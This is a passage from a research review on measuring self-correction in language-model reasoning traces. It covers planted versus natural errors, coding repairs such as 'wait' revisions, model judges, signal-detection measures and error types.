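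The other control tests whether a few relevant sentences, once written, may be enough to keep the model on topic after the restart, while the steering is still on. The researchers compared steered continuations in 447 cases. The continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no prefix, 30.4 with an ordinary relevant passage of matching length, and 54.5 with the text that the model had written after its correction. Relevant context explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from something specific in the corrective text or from a change in the model's internal activity, and the experiment doesn't show which.

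Steering is useful for studying this kind of question, but the 3.8% figure is not a rate of self-repair in ordinary use. The steering continues throughout the response, and the result depends on its strength. The judge also counted only explicit restarts, so the figure excludes cases where a model drifted back to the subject without one.

### Evidence from newer experiments

Later work supports part of Tsui's account. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* covers four open model families, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It concludes that these models mainly fail to detect their errors as they write, since their reasoning does respond when an experimenter inserts a sign of doubt. The models also struggled to correct errors, solving under 40% of cases even when the error's location was known. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot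 in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) starts from Tsui's 64.5% figure to develop a mathematical theory of how errors spread through a model, but citing the figure adds no evidence for it.

Phan and colleagues complicate the claim that reasoning models have little trouble with their own errors. They planted arithmetic errors at the start of traces and examined both the trace and the answer. On school word problems, Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected 42.7% of the errors. Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces explicitly corrected under 6%, but in 55–78% of cases they gave the right answer even though the trace was still wrong. Tsui scored only final answers, as did Silver and colleagues, but a study of self-repair must also code the text to distinguish visible repairs from silent corrections.

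Most of the experiments on planted errors and steering used open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. Tsui also tested two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4. All of these are far behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for current frontier systems. Prefilling and steering need access that developers of closed models seldom give. Outsiders studying frontier systems can therefore often use only natural errors, and only where the developer shows the raw trace.

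### A recommended design

Researchers should measure the rate of self-repair on errors the model makes naturally. They give the model problems whose steps a program can check, use a prompt that asks only for a solution, and keep every trace, whether or not the final answer is correct. The sample has to be large. If 5% of traces contain an error and the model corrects a fifth of those errors, 10,000 traces yield about 500 errors and 100 corrections. Harder problems yield more errors per trace, but their steps are harder to check.

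Planted pairs are better for comparisons, such as testing whether a model detects wrong signs more readily than wrong digits or whether one version of a model does better than another, because each comparison can use the same errors in the same positions, with an error-free twin for every case. The planted errors should match the natural sample in type, position and distance from the end of the problem. If the model's probabilities are available, the researcher can plant wrong continuations to which the model assigns high probability, as Silver and colleagues suggest.

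The last step is to compare the results from natural and planted errors. The researcher cuts a few hundred transcripts just after a natural error, has the model continue them, and codes the continuations in the same way as those from the planted pairs. Suppose the model corrects 60% of planted wrong digits and 30% of planted wrong signs, but only 20% and 10% of the natural ones. The planted errors then exaggerate the correction rates but preserve their order, so the researcher can still use them to compare digit and sign errors. If the order reverses, the planted pairs are measuring something else, and the researcher should rely only on the results from natural errors.

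## Finding and coding repairs in model text

To count repairs, researchers need rules for identifying a repair and marking where its parts begin and end. Levelt's labels for speech cover most of this. Reasoning traces need one more label because later steps often build on a wrong number, and a model can correct the number without correcting the results it calculated from it.

### Coding a single repair

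Suppose a user asks a model for 17 × 24 + 12, and the trace reads: "17 × 24 = 398. Adding 12 gives 410. Wait, 17 × 24 is 408, so the total is 420." A coder works through it in six steps:

1. Find the first wrong statement and mark the shortest stretch that has to change to make it right. Here that is "398", the reparandum.
2. Mark the cut-off, where the text stops going forward. It comes after "410."
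3. Mark the revision marker, "Wait". If the text turns back without one, record that there is none.
4. Mark the restart point, the earlier place that the text returns to. The model goes back to "17 × 24" and repeats it, much as Levelt's speaker repeated "from".
5. Record the change, from 398 to 408, and whether the new version is right.
6. List the later results that depended on the reparandum, and record whether the model updated each one. It had calculated 410 from 398, and it replaces 410 with 420.

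The total of 410 is wrong, but the addition is correct, so coders should mark the total as inherited from the first error. If they counted it as a second error, a fully repaired trace would seem to contain two errors and one repair.

The last two steps separate outcomes that look the same in a search for "wait". If the model had written "Wait, 17 × 24 is 408" and then answered 410, the repair would have been correct but incomplete. If it had written 388 instead of 408, the repair would have failed. If the trace had read "17 × 24 = 398. Adding 12 gives 420", the model would have corrected the error silently, with no cut-off, marker or restart point to record.

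Marking the exact span takes more work than marking a whole step as wrong, but many traces have no clear steps. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, had language models pick out the wrong fragments in worked solutions. The models often paraphrased the fragments, so another model had to match them to the original wording, which worked for 98.1% of them on average. The researchers also compared four single annotators with reference labels that GPT-5 and o3 had produced together, on a scale where 100 means an exact token match. The four scored only between 44 and 71 on faulty MATH-500 solutions, but they rightly left nearly everything unmarked on error-free ones. The low scores could come from missed errors or from spans drawn differently, and these can't be told apart from the scores alone.

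Coders should store positions as character numbers, because models split the same text into tokens differently. A program can later convert these positions into tokens or sentences. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), a study of bursts of backtracking in 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, records character positions for every line of text. A line is too long a unit for coding repairs, since the whole example above would fit on one, but the same method works for shorter spans.

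The restart point also shows how well the model located its error. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) grades this on small Sudoku puzzles, where the model names the numbered step it is returning to. A return is "valid" if that step exists and comes earlier, "correct" if it leads from a wrong state back to a right one, and "perfect" if it leads to the last right state before the error. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 6, returning to step 5 is perfect, while returning to step 2 is correct but discards steps 3 to 5, which were right. In ordinary prose, the coder has to infer the restart point from what the model repeats.

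### Failed and repeated repairs

Many repairs take more than one attempt. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) worked out rules for such cases while labelling 1,403 errors by agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. They separately code where the error starts, where the agent first shows that it has noticed, and where the error is fixed. In one trace, an agent looking for flights selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" there at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8. The coders also write down what would count as fixing each error, so that an agent's announcement of a correction isn't enough.

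The agents recovered from 725 of the errors. In 172 of these cases, nearly a quarter, the coders could find no visible sign that the agent had noticed the error. A coding scheme that requires an acknowledgement would miss all 172. The recovery rate doesn't apply to spontaneous self-repair, because agents see the screen after each action and often respond to that feedback.

Two of their rules apply directly to traces. Failed attempts before a recovery belong to the same event as the original error, and an error that returns after a successful recovery starts a new event. So "17 × 24 = 398. Wait, 388. No, 408" contains one error and one repair, which succeeds on the second attempt. If the model writes 398 again ten lines later, that counts as a new error.

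Without such rules, chains of markers inflate the count. In one version of OLMo-3, Kou and colleagues found 36 occurrences of "wait" in a single solution. Some introduced values that were already right, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1." Doubled forms such as "Wait, wait" made up 12% of all occurrences before reinforcement learning and 21% after.

Chains also appear in ordinary replies. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), a hobby project, reports that on 6 September 2025 a user of X posted a screenshot in which GPT-5 failed to recognise that there is no seahorse emoji. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes a similar reply, in which ChatGPT produced horses, unicorns and sea animals in turn, with comments such as "Wait, no, yes, here you go, no, not at all." It eventually reached the right answer and suggested combining existing emojis.

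The attempts all rest on the assumption that the emoji exists, and no replacement can succeed while that assumption stands. Under the rules above, the assumption is the reparandum, the wrong emojis are failed attempts, and the repair succeeds only when the reply gives the assumption up. A coder who treated each wrong emoji as a separate error would instead count many errors and almost as many repairs. A news report about one conversation shows that such chains occur outside mathematics, but not how common they are.

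### Classes of repair

Levelt's classes carry over to traces with some changes. The examples here are invented.

| Class | Example | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error repair | "17 × 24 = 398. Wait, it's 408." | a false statement |
| Appropriateness repair | "Add it to the total, that is, add 12 to 408." | the wording becomes clearer |
| | "So x is positive. More precisely, x is at least 3." | the claim becomes narrower |
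| Change of plan | "I could list every case. Actually, a formula is quicker." | the method |
| Marker with no change | "The product is 408. Wait, 17 × 24 … yes, 408." | nothing |

To separate error repairs from appropriateness repairs, coders can ask whether the first version was false. "All primes are odd, or rather, all primes above 2 are" is an error repair because the original claim was false, even though the revision only narrows it. The same test separates error repairs from changes of plan. Dropping a method is an error repair if the model found a false step, and a change of plan if the model dropped it because it was slow.

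Changes of message were rare in Levelt's corpus, where speakers were describing a pattern in front of them. A model working on a hard problem has to search for a method, so changes of plan should be much more common in its traces. Counting them as error repairs would overstate how many mistakes the model makes and fixes.

The last class looks like Levelt's covert repairs, but coders should not presume that the model had any hidden trouble. They should record only that a marker appeared and the text stayed the same. Experiments are needed to determine whether the check affected the answer.

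Sometimes a model replaces a correct statement with a wrong one. This looks like an error repair, but the original statement had no error, so coders should label it separately. Otherwise a model that often abandons correct answers would get credit for correcting itself.

### Evidence and suspicion

Coders can also record what came just before the repair. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* separates corrections triggered by evidence from those triggered by suspicion. In one evidence-triggered case, a model calculated a length as −2200/286 and wrote, "Wait, negative length? That can't be." In a suspicion-triggered case, a model was analysing a game correctly when it wrote, "Wait, maybe I'm getting confused."

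GPT-5 first looked for traces in which the model took a wrong path, recognised the error, changed course and reached the right answer, and then classified the trigger. In a separate sample of 80 responses per model, GPT-5 judged whether the model was on a wrong path when it expressed doubt without evidence.

| Reasoning model | Evidence-triggered | Suspicion-triggered | Suspicion as share of both | Doubts raised on a wrong path |
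| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 475 | 256 | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 471 | 209 | 30.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 576 | 179 | 23.7% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 484 | 138 | 22.2% | 15.8% |

Six models without reasoning training gave 4,800 responses each but made only 124 such corrections in total, 16 of them after suspicion alone. The paper argues that suspicion is valuable even though about three-quarters of doubts are about correct reasoning, because many errors never produce a contradiction for a model to react to. This is plausible, but the counts can't settle it because they cover only traces that ended in the right answer. They leave out every case where doubt led a model to a wrong answer or a correction failed.

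In the trace about 17 × 24, nothing before "Wait" shows that 398 is wrong, so the repair counts as suspicion-triggered. If the model had first written "398 isn't divisible by 17", it would count as evidence-triggered. The label describes only the text, so a coder would still have to record the repair as suspicion-triggered even if the model had computed something that contradicted 398 without writing it down, which it may have done.

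### Word lists, rules and model judges

People can code a few hundred traces by hand. For larger sets, researchers use one of three kinds of detector.

The easiest way to find repairs is to count words and phrases from a list. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) fixed its list before running its interventions, so the words couldn't be adjusted to suit the results. The list contains "oops" and "scratch that", but also "instead" and "rather than", which often appear without any correction. The paper notes that the list hasn't been checked against hand labels and uses it only to compare conditions. Those comparisons can still be skewed, because the paper counts phrases in the trace but divides by the length of the whole output. A longer final answer therefore lowers the rate even when the trace stays the same.

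Comparing repairs across models is risky. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), which tests whether models can follow paths in images, uses a different list of search terms for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash don't show their full traces, so the paper searches their summaries instead. A difference between two models could come from the lists or from what the summaries leave out. Comparing one model's repairs on easy and hard images is safer, because the list and the type of text stay the same.

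Broad word lists can also pick up many ordinary connectives. Kou and colleagues' list includes "but" and "however". In three of their models that had stopped writing "wait" or never used it, "however" made up at least 99.6% of the listed words that opened a sentence. Short lists miss substitutes for the listed words. In the study of evidence and suspicion, models blocked from writing nine words, including "wait", "actually" and "check", sometimes wrote "hold on" or "let me verify" instead.

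The second kind of detector looks for changed values. A program could detect that the trace gives 17 × 24 first as 398 and then as 408. It needs no revision marker, so it can find corrections that a word list misses. But values also change for many other reasons. A solution may try x = 2 and then x = 3, or use the same letter for two quantities. Kou and colleagues tested such a detector on continuations of correct steps and discarded its results. Another language model confirmed a changed value in only 5 of the 50 passages the detector had flagged. The detector also missed all 19 passages where that model agreed that a judged revision had changed a value. Rules like this may do better where the format is fixed, as in a Sudoku grid, but they will miss appropriateness repairs and changes of plan.

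The third option is a model judge, a language model that reads the trace and labels the repairs. It can handle paraphrase and context, but its results depend on its instructions. The judge in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reasoning towards the best explanation, looks for places where a trace updates or abandons a stated hypothesis. Its instructions exclude simple contrast words and require a short quotation for every case. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) asks its judge for the numbers of the steps in which the model abandons or corrects an idea, a calculation or an approach. Both definitions count changes of plan together with error repairs, so their totals can't be compared with Levelt's error repairs and can't safely be compared with each other. Asking for quotations is useful because a program can check whether the quoted words occur in the trace.

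### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can improve a model's accuracy without teaching it to write "wait", although many researchers had treated the rise of such words during this training as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. In 17 of the 18 reinforcement learning runs described earlier, which started from models without the word, it stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, while the median accuracy gain across all 18 was 42.9 points. One resulting model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, wrote "wait" 4 times in 2.4 million tokens, although its accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 10.8% to 91.4%. Some of that gain reflects a prompt format that suited the original model badly, but the other runs show the same pattern overall.

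In the one exception, a version of Qwen3-4B went from using the word once in 434,190 tokens to using it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the original model, whose early training included a larger share of synthetic and reasoning data than usual.

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces had a very different effect. Of 14 models that did not use "wait" before training on traces, 13 used it afterward, and the group's median rate was 3.54 per 1,000 tokens. The remaining model mostly opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps". Models evidently learn which words to use to express doubt from the traces they train on, and those words do not always include "wait".

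Once a model uses the word, reinforcement learning can make it use the word more or less often. In OLMo-3, the word's rate rose from 5.07 to 12.68 per 1,000 tokens under the developers' training recipe. Kou and colleagues ran a different recipe from the same starting point, and after 400 steps the rate had fallen to 0.81 times its original value. Under the developers' recipe, it had risen to 1.58 times its original value by the same step.

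They also tested the cause more directly. They fine-tuned a small model on 512 correct traces in which sentences opened with "Wait,", after which it wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the word did not appear once in over 3 million tokens, and accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also vanished when they repeated the experiment with a longer length limit and counted only finished responses. This check was needed because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had run into the original limit and received no reward, so the training might simply have favoured short answers.

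Researchers therefore need to know how often a model used "wait" before reinforcement learning to tell from a count whether the training taught it to reflect. A low count doesn't show that a model reasons badly, since most of these models improved greatly without the word. The word also doesn't always express doubt. In text from OLMo-3 just after the training stage that introduced the word, human annotators judged only 15 of the 27 occurrences they examined to be reflective.

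The count also depends on the sampling temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens. The final OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6. During training, the share of instances written exactly as "Wait," fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, so a search for that form alone would have missed much of the increase.

Most of this evidence is observational, and it comes from mathematics in English and from models with at most 32 billion parameters. It shows the stage of training at which models start writing "wait", but not which training examples are responsible. Models that don't use the word are also getting harder to find. All four Qwen3.5 models that Kou and colleagues tested already wrote it before any post-training, 0.93 to 1.96 times per 1,000 tokens.

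### When a judge gets the trend wrong

Kou and colleagues also used model judges to measure how often OLMo-3 revised its statements, rather than how often it wrote "wait". According to the labels from their main judge, Qwen2.5-7B, revisions fell from 18.0 to 13.8 per 100 sentences during reinforcement learning. To check this, a panel of ten annotators with PhD-level training labeled 60 sentences, drawn from the model before the training and from a late stage of it. The annotators saw no suggested answers and settled each label by discussion. The sample contained a larger share of sentences with markers than ordinary text does, so the researchers weighted the results to correct for that.

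| Labels from | Revisions before | Revisions late in training | Agreement with the panel (kappa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% | 0.71 |

On the same sentences, the panel found that revisions had become more common, and the main judge found the opposite. The main judge's kappa of 0.64 was little indication of this error, because the other judge got the direction right with a kappa only slightly higher. Kappa combines all the sentences into one figure, so it doesn't show where the mistakes are. The main judge's were concentrated in text from before the training, where it labelled many ordinary sentences as revisions, and this made it get the trend wrong. A judge that makes the same mistakes at every stage can still show a trend correctly.

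Sixty sentences are too few to estimate precisely how much revisions increased. The 95% interval for the panel's later figure runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. But the sample was large enough to cast doubt on the judge's result, and Kou and colleagues moved their findings on revision rates out of the main text, following a rule they had set before the audit. The simple rule for finding revisions did worse than either judge, with a kappa of 0.3.

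### What a study should report

Readers can interpret a count of repairs only if the study gives them at least the following:

- the type of text (full trace, summary or answer), the sampling temperature, the length limit and the share of responses that reached it
- the complete word list or judge prompt, the judge's version, and whether the researchers fixed them before seeing the results
- the unit of counting, the denominator, and the rules for chains and inherited errors
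- separate counts for each class of repair, including markers with no change and changes from right to wrong
- a comparison with human labels for every model or training stage in the study, showing how many repairs the detector missed and how many it invented

The human sample should include passages that no detector flagged, because flagged passages alone can't show what the detector missed. Raw counts are more useful than kappa alone, which can be low simply because repairs are rare. In another audit by Kou and colleagues, the main judge's kappa was 0.19, while a measure of agreement less sensitive to rarity was 0.79 for the same labels.

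At least two people should code part of the sample independently, and the study should report how often they agreed before discussing their labels. Neither annotation effort described above did this. The panel for OLMo-3 produced only consensus labels. Duan and colleagues had people verify every label, but the reviewers could see the models' labels and explanations, which may have made them more likely to agree.

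Levelt's judges agreed on the type of repair in 73% of cases, which is a useful comparison for coders of model traces. If the judges chose among the five types in the proportions of the final corpus, they would have agreed on about 33% of cases by chance, so 73% is equivalent to a kappa of roughly 0.6. But they were sorting repairs that someone had already found. Coders of traces also have to find the repairs and decide where each one begins, so they should report agreement on those decisions separately. Coders who match the 73% on type may still disagree about how many repairs there are.

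## Measuring how often errors are caught, by type of error

Calculating a detection rate for model text, as for speech, requires counting all the errors, including those left unrepaired. Suppose that in a hundred solutions, one model makes 400 errors and repairs 40, while another makes 20 and repairs 10. The first model repairs more errors but corrects only a tenth of those it makes, while the second corrects half.

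### What to divide by

The repair rate is the share of all errors in the text that the model repairs, so coders should look for errors first and for repairs afterwards. A repair draws attention to the error before it, so if coders look for both at once, the errors they miss will mostly be unrepaired ones. If a model repairs 30 of 100 errors and the coders miss 20 of the other 70, the measured rate is 37.5% (30 of 80) instead of 30%.

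Some studies calculate the rate per trace instead of per error. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* counts a recovery when a trace with at least one detected failure still ends in the right answer. A trace with three errors counts once, even if the model fixes two and misses the third. Across all traces in that paper, self-correction was only modestly associated with right answers, but among traces with a detected failure, the association was strong, at 39 percentage points. Traces with no detected failure ended correctly 96–99% of the time, so self-correction had little room to improve them.

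A model can also notice that something is wrong without finding where, or find the faulty step and still get it wrong. A study should therefore report three rates, each with all errors as the denominator:

- the noticing rate, for errors followed by a visible sign of trouble, such as a revision marker or a remark that a result looks impossible
- the locating rate, for errors where the text goes back to the faulty step
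- the correction rate, for errors that the later text or the answer sets right

Suppose a model makes 200 errors. It shows a sign of trouble after 80 of them (40%), returns to the right step in 60 of those cases (30% of all errors) and corrects 45 of those 60 (22.5% of all errors). If it also corrects another 15 errors without comment, the correction rate rises to 30%, while the noticing rate stays at 40%. A model that makes most of its corrections without comment can have a correction rate higher than its noticing rate.

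### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A model that wrote "wait" after every sentence would have a perfect noticing rate. To allow for this, researchers also need to know how often the same markers follow correct text. The hit rate is the share of errors followed by a marker, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct passages followed by one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two rates into two other measures:

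d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

Sensitivity, d', is 0 when markers are as common after correct text as after errors, and it grows as the two rates diverge. The criterion, c, describes how readily the model writes markers overall. It is 0 when the model's miss rate equals its false-alarm rate, positive when the model writes few markers, and negative when the model writes many.

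Kou and colleagues applied these measures to OLMo-3, using their pairs of prefixes with and without a planted error. They recorded whether a revision marker appeared within two sentences. These are their results for "wait" before and after reinforcement learning:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hit) | z(false alarm) | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 47.1% | 19.9% | −0.07 | −0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
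| After | 73.7% | 25.4% | 0.63 | −0.66 | 1.29 | 0.01 |

In the first row, d' is −0.07 + 0.85 and c is (0.07 + 0.85)/2, apart from rounding in the last digit. In the second row, c is close to 0 because the miss rate (26.3%) and the false alarm rate (25.4%) are almost equal.

Both rates rose, as they would if the model wrote "wait" more often, but its use of the word also distinguished errors from correct steps better than before. If d' had stayed at 0.77, a hit rate of 73.7% would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 45%, but the actual rate was 25.4%. Kou and colleagues had instead expected the word to become a habit, with more false alarms and no gain in sensitivity.

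The results depend on which words count as markers. When Kou and colleagues counted any marker on their list, which includes "but" and "however", d' was lower both before reinforcement learning (0.57) and after it (1.09). The longer list picks up more errors but also raises the false-alarm rate, to 34.7% before and 37.8% after. The gain in sensitivity also depends on earlier training. Two other OLMo-3 models had learned from written reasoning before their reinforcement learning. With any marker counted, d' rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

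The test covers only planted arithmetic errors, and models can miss natural errors that look just like planted ones. It detects corrections only by markers such as "wait", so a silent correction counts as a miss, and a "wait" counts as a hit even if the model goes on to question something else. A marker in the third sentence after the error is too late to count, which penalises a model that finishes a line of working before checking it.

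The formulas can't use a rate of 0% or 100%, which has no finite z, so Kou and colleagues apply a standard correction that adds half a case to the hits or false alarms and one case to the total. No hits in 50 trials then becomes 0.5 in 51, or about 1%. The formulas also assume that the evidence of an error follows a bell curve of the same width after correct and incorrect steps, which a single pair of rates can't confirm. How far a marker should lower a reader's confidence in a step also depends on how common errors are.

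### Six types of error

A single detection rate for all errors is hard to interpret because it depends on how common each type of error is. Coders can sort errors into six types by what the wrong statement conflicts with.

| Type | How to recognise it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation | the inputs and the operation are right, but the result is wrong | "17 × 24 = 398" |
| Copying | a value differs from the same value earlier in the trace | "The total is 408. Half of 480 is 240." |
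| Misread premise | a statement conflicts with the problem | the problem gives 24 boxes, and the trace says there are 23 |
| Invalid inference | the conclusion does not follow from the steps before it | "x² = 9, so x must be 3." |
| Wrong plan | every statement is true, but the method can't answer the question | finding the area when the problem asks for the perimeter |
| Wrong fact | a claim from outside the problem is false | "A heptagon has eight sides." |

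A program can check most calculations and many copied values. Premises must be checked against the problem, and facts against a reference work. Coders are most likely to disagree about inferences and plans, so a study should report agreement for each type separately.

Published schemes usually divide errors more coarsely than the six types do. *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) separates calculation errors, such as flipped signs and dropped terms, from reasoning errors, such as misapplied rules and unjustified steps. One opening with a planted error gives the interior angle of a regular polygon as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n. This could count as a misapplied rule, and so a reasoning error, in the paper's scheme, but under the six types a misremembered formula is a wrong fact.

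### What is known about each type

The evidence is best for calculation errors, and it includes the only figures here with a false-alarm rate. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the start of a solution to a school word problem, either correct or altered, and scored the final answers. An arithmetic error lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell by 58 points for Ministral 3B, 35 for Llama 3.1 8B and 7 for GPT-5.2, but did not fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash.

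These losses don't show how often the models noticed errors, because the researchers scored only the answers. In their examples, GPT-4o-mini continued from the incorrect sum 42 + 14 = 54. Gemini 3 Flash recalculated a wrong amount and wrote that the partial solution contained a typo. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution, then gave the right value without saying what had been wrong. Gemini's comment suggests that it treated the partial solution as someone else's work, so its correction is weak evidence about self-repair.

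The same study changed units partway through solutions, for example by replacing 240 minutes with 14,400 seconds, and accuracy fell by about 9 points. But the two values are equal, and many of the questions don't specify a unit for the answer. Coders should count such a change as an error only if the trace later treats the seconds as minutes.

The evidence on misread premises is mostly single cases, such as Llama 3.3 correcting an overtime rate after returning to the problem statement. None of these experiments gives a separate rate for copying errors, which a model could also detect by comparing two numbers.

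Reasoning models usually recover from wrong facts and invalid steps, at least on problems they can solve. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered models' own traces at five points and sampled eight continuations from each, using only problems that every model had solved. In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer for nearly every problem, whether the researchers had inserted a false mathematical claim, a faulty step or unrelated text. After they inserted an invented rule about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem.

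A classifier also marked sentences that expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. It marked 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed traces. The share rose after every kind of insertion, but rose least after a correct step by another model. Even a correct step could be followed by "wait" and then a remark that the step was correct after all. Unfamiliar text can therefore prompt doubt even when it contains no error.

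The nearest evidence on wrong plans comes from inserting the opening of an unrelated line of reasoning. In a follow-up on logic problems, von Recum and colleagues appended "Wait" after each insertion. This raised the share of problems with a majority of right answers by 6.6 to 20.5 points when the insertion opened an unrelated line of reasoning, with the largest gains for early insertions, but by about one point or less when it was a wrong fact or a faulty step. A false statement often produces a contradiction that the model can react to, while an irrelevant line of reasoning may not. The same could be true of a bad plan, although an unsuitable method is much harder to recognise than an unrelated topic.

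Models that miss an error on their own may still find it when asked. BIG-Bench Mistake is a test in which a model reads a flawed solution and names the first wrong step. These are some of the percentages correct that von Recum and colleagues report:

| Model | Bracket matching | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Tracking objects | Sorting words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
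| Qwen3-30B, instruct | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
| o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

The thinking version of Qwen3 was hardly better than the instruct version at locating arithmetic errors, but was 20 points better on logical deduction and 48 points better on sorting. A study that planted only arithmetic errors could therefore miss most of the difference between two models. The columns divide the results by task, though, and a task can contain several types of error.

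Missing steps don't fit any of the six types, because nothing in the text is false. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked six vision-language models to find errors in reasoning about a picture. Missing steps were the hardest errors to detect for every model, as they were for people, and the models' answers about them varied between samples. Missing steps may also do little harm. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal removed steps and asked for the answer directly, accuracy fell by only about 2 points on average.

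### Detection, location and correction on request

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, separates self-correction into detection, localization and correction. Three older models each attempted 500 of the harder school word problems. For each wrong solution, Li used one prompt to ask the model whether its solution was correct and another to ask it to check and correct the solution. One further condition added a hint about which step was wrong to the second prompt, and another gave the model up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

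| Model | Wrong solutions | Called wrong | Corrected | Corrected with hint | Corrected in up to three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

The clearest result is that a model can correct a solution without calling it wrong. Claude 3 Haiku called 15 of its solutions wrong but corrected 43, so it corrected at least 28 that it had not called wrong. It probably solved some problems again and got a different answer, without identifying an error.

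The detection figures can't show which model is best at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, because Li tested only wrong solutions. GPT-3.5's 81.5% could reflect good judgement or a tendency to answer "incorrect". Its d', which measures how well it separates the two kinds of solution, would be about 2.2 if it also rejected 10% of correct solutions, but about 0.05 if it rejected 80% of them.

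The hints came from each model's own attempt to find the faulty step, and Li does not report how often those attempts were right. Li says the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8. For the other two models, the hints may have pointed to the wrong step.

Li also proposes the error-depth hypothesis, that stronger models make fewer mistakes but deeper ones, in problem setup or logic, which are harder to correct. DeepSeek had the highest accuracy, at 94%, and the lowest correction rate. By the models' own labels, calculation errors made up 22% of DeepSeek's errors and 62% of GPT-3.5's.

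A model's overall detection rate can fall just because its mix of errors changes. Suppose two models each catch 60% of their calculation errors and 20% of their wrong plans. If 80% of the first model's errors are calculation errors and the rest are wrong plans, it catches 52% of its errors overall. If the second model has the reverse proportions, it catches only 28%, although it is just as good at detecting each type.

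Li has too little data to establish the hypothesis. DeepSeek corrected 5 of 30 solutions, and the 95% interval for that rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. Its error types make up 44%, 33% and 22% of the total, which matches 4, 3 and 2 out of nine errors but no split of 30. Claude 3 Haiku also fits the hypothesis poorly, since it had the highest correction rate but only 37% of its errors were calculation errors. A better test would compare correction rates within each error type, with the types labeled by people or a program.

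Li's results, like the corrections that follow an inserted "Wait", show what a model can do once prompted, not how often it would start checking by itself. Tsui found 179.5% more correction words after errors in the user's message than after the same errors in the model's own text on one set of problems, and 73.6% more on another. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that larger models were better at labelling a thought as unhelpful when asked, but no better, and sometimes worse, at recovering after the researchers inserted an irrelevant thought into the models' reasoning.

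### Early and late errors

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* that late errors lower accuracy more than early ones, even though more steps can inherit an early error. They call this late-stage fragility. They planted errors in correct solutions to school word problems and had Qwen2.5-7B continue. In four-step solutions, changing a number at step 2 lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 29.6 at step 3 and 51.7 at step 4. They suggest that the model becomes committed to its line of reasoning and less able to revise it.

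A simpler explanation is that a late error leaves less text in which to correct it. Suppose the model has a 46% chance of catching an error at each later step, counting the final answer as a step. It has three chances to catch an error made at step 2, two for step 3 and one for step 4, so 16%, 29% and 54% of the errors would go uncaught. The observed losses in accuracy were 15%, 31% and 54% of the original 95.75%. The 46% comes from the last of these losses, so only the first two test the explanation, but both fit a constant chance of catching an error at each step.

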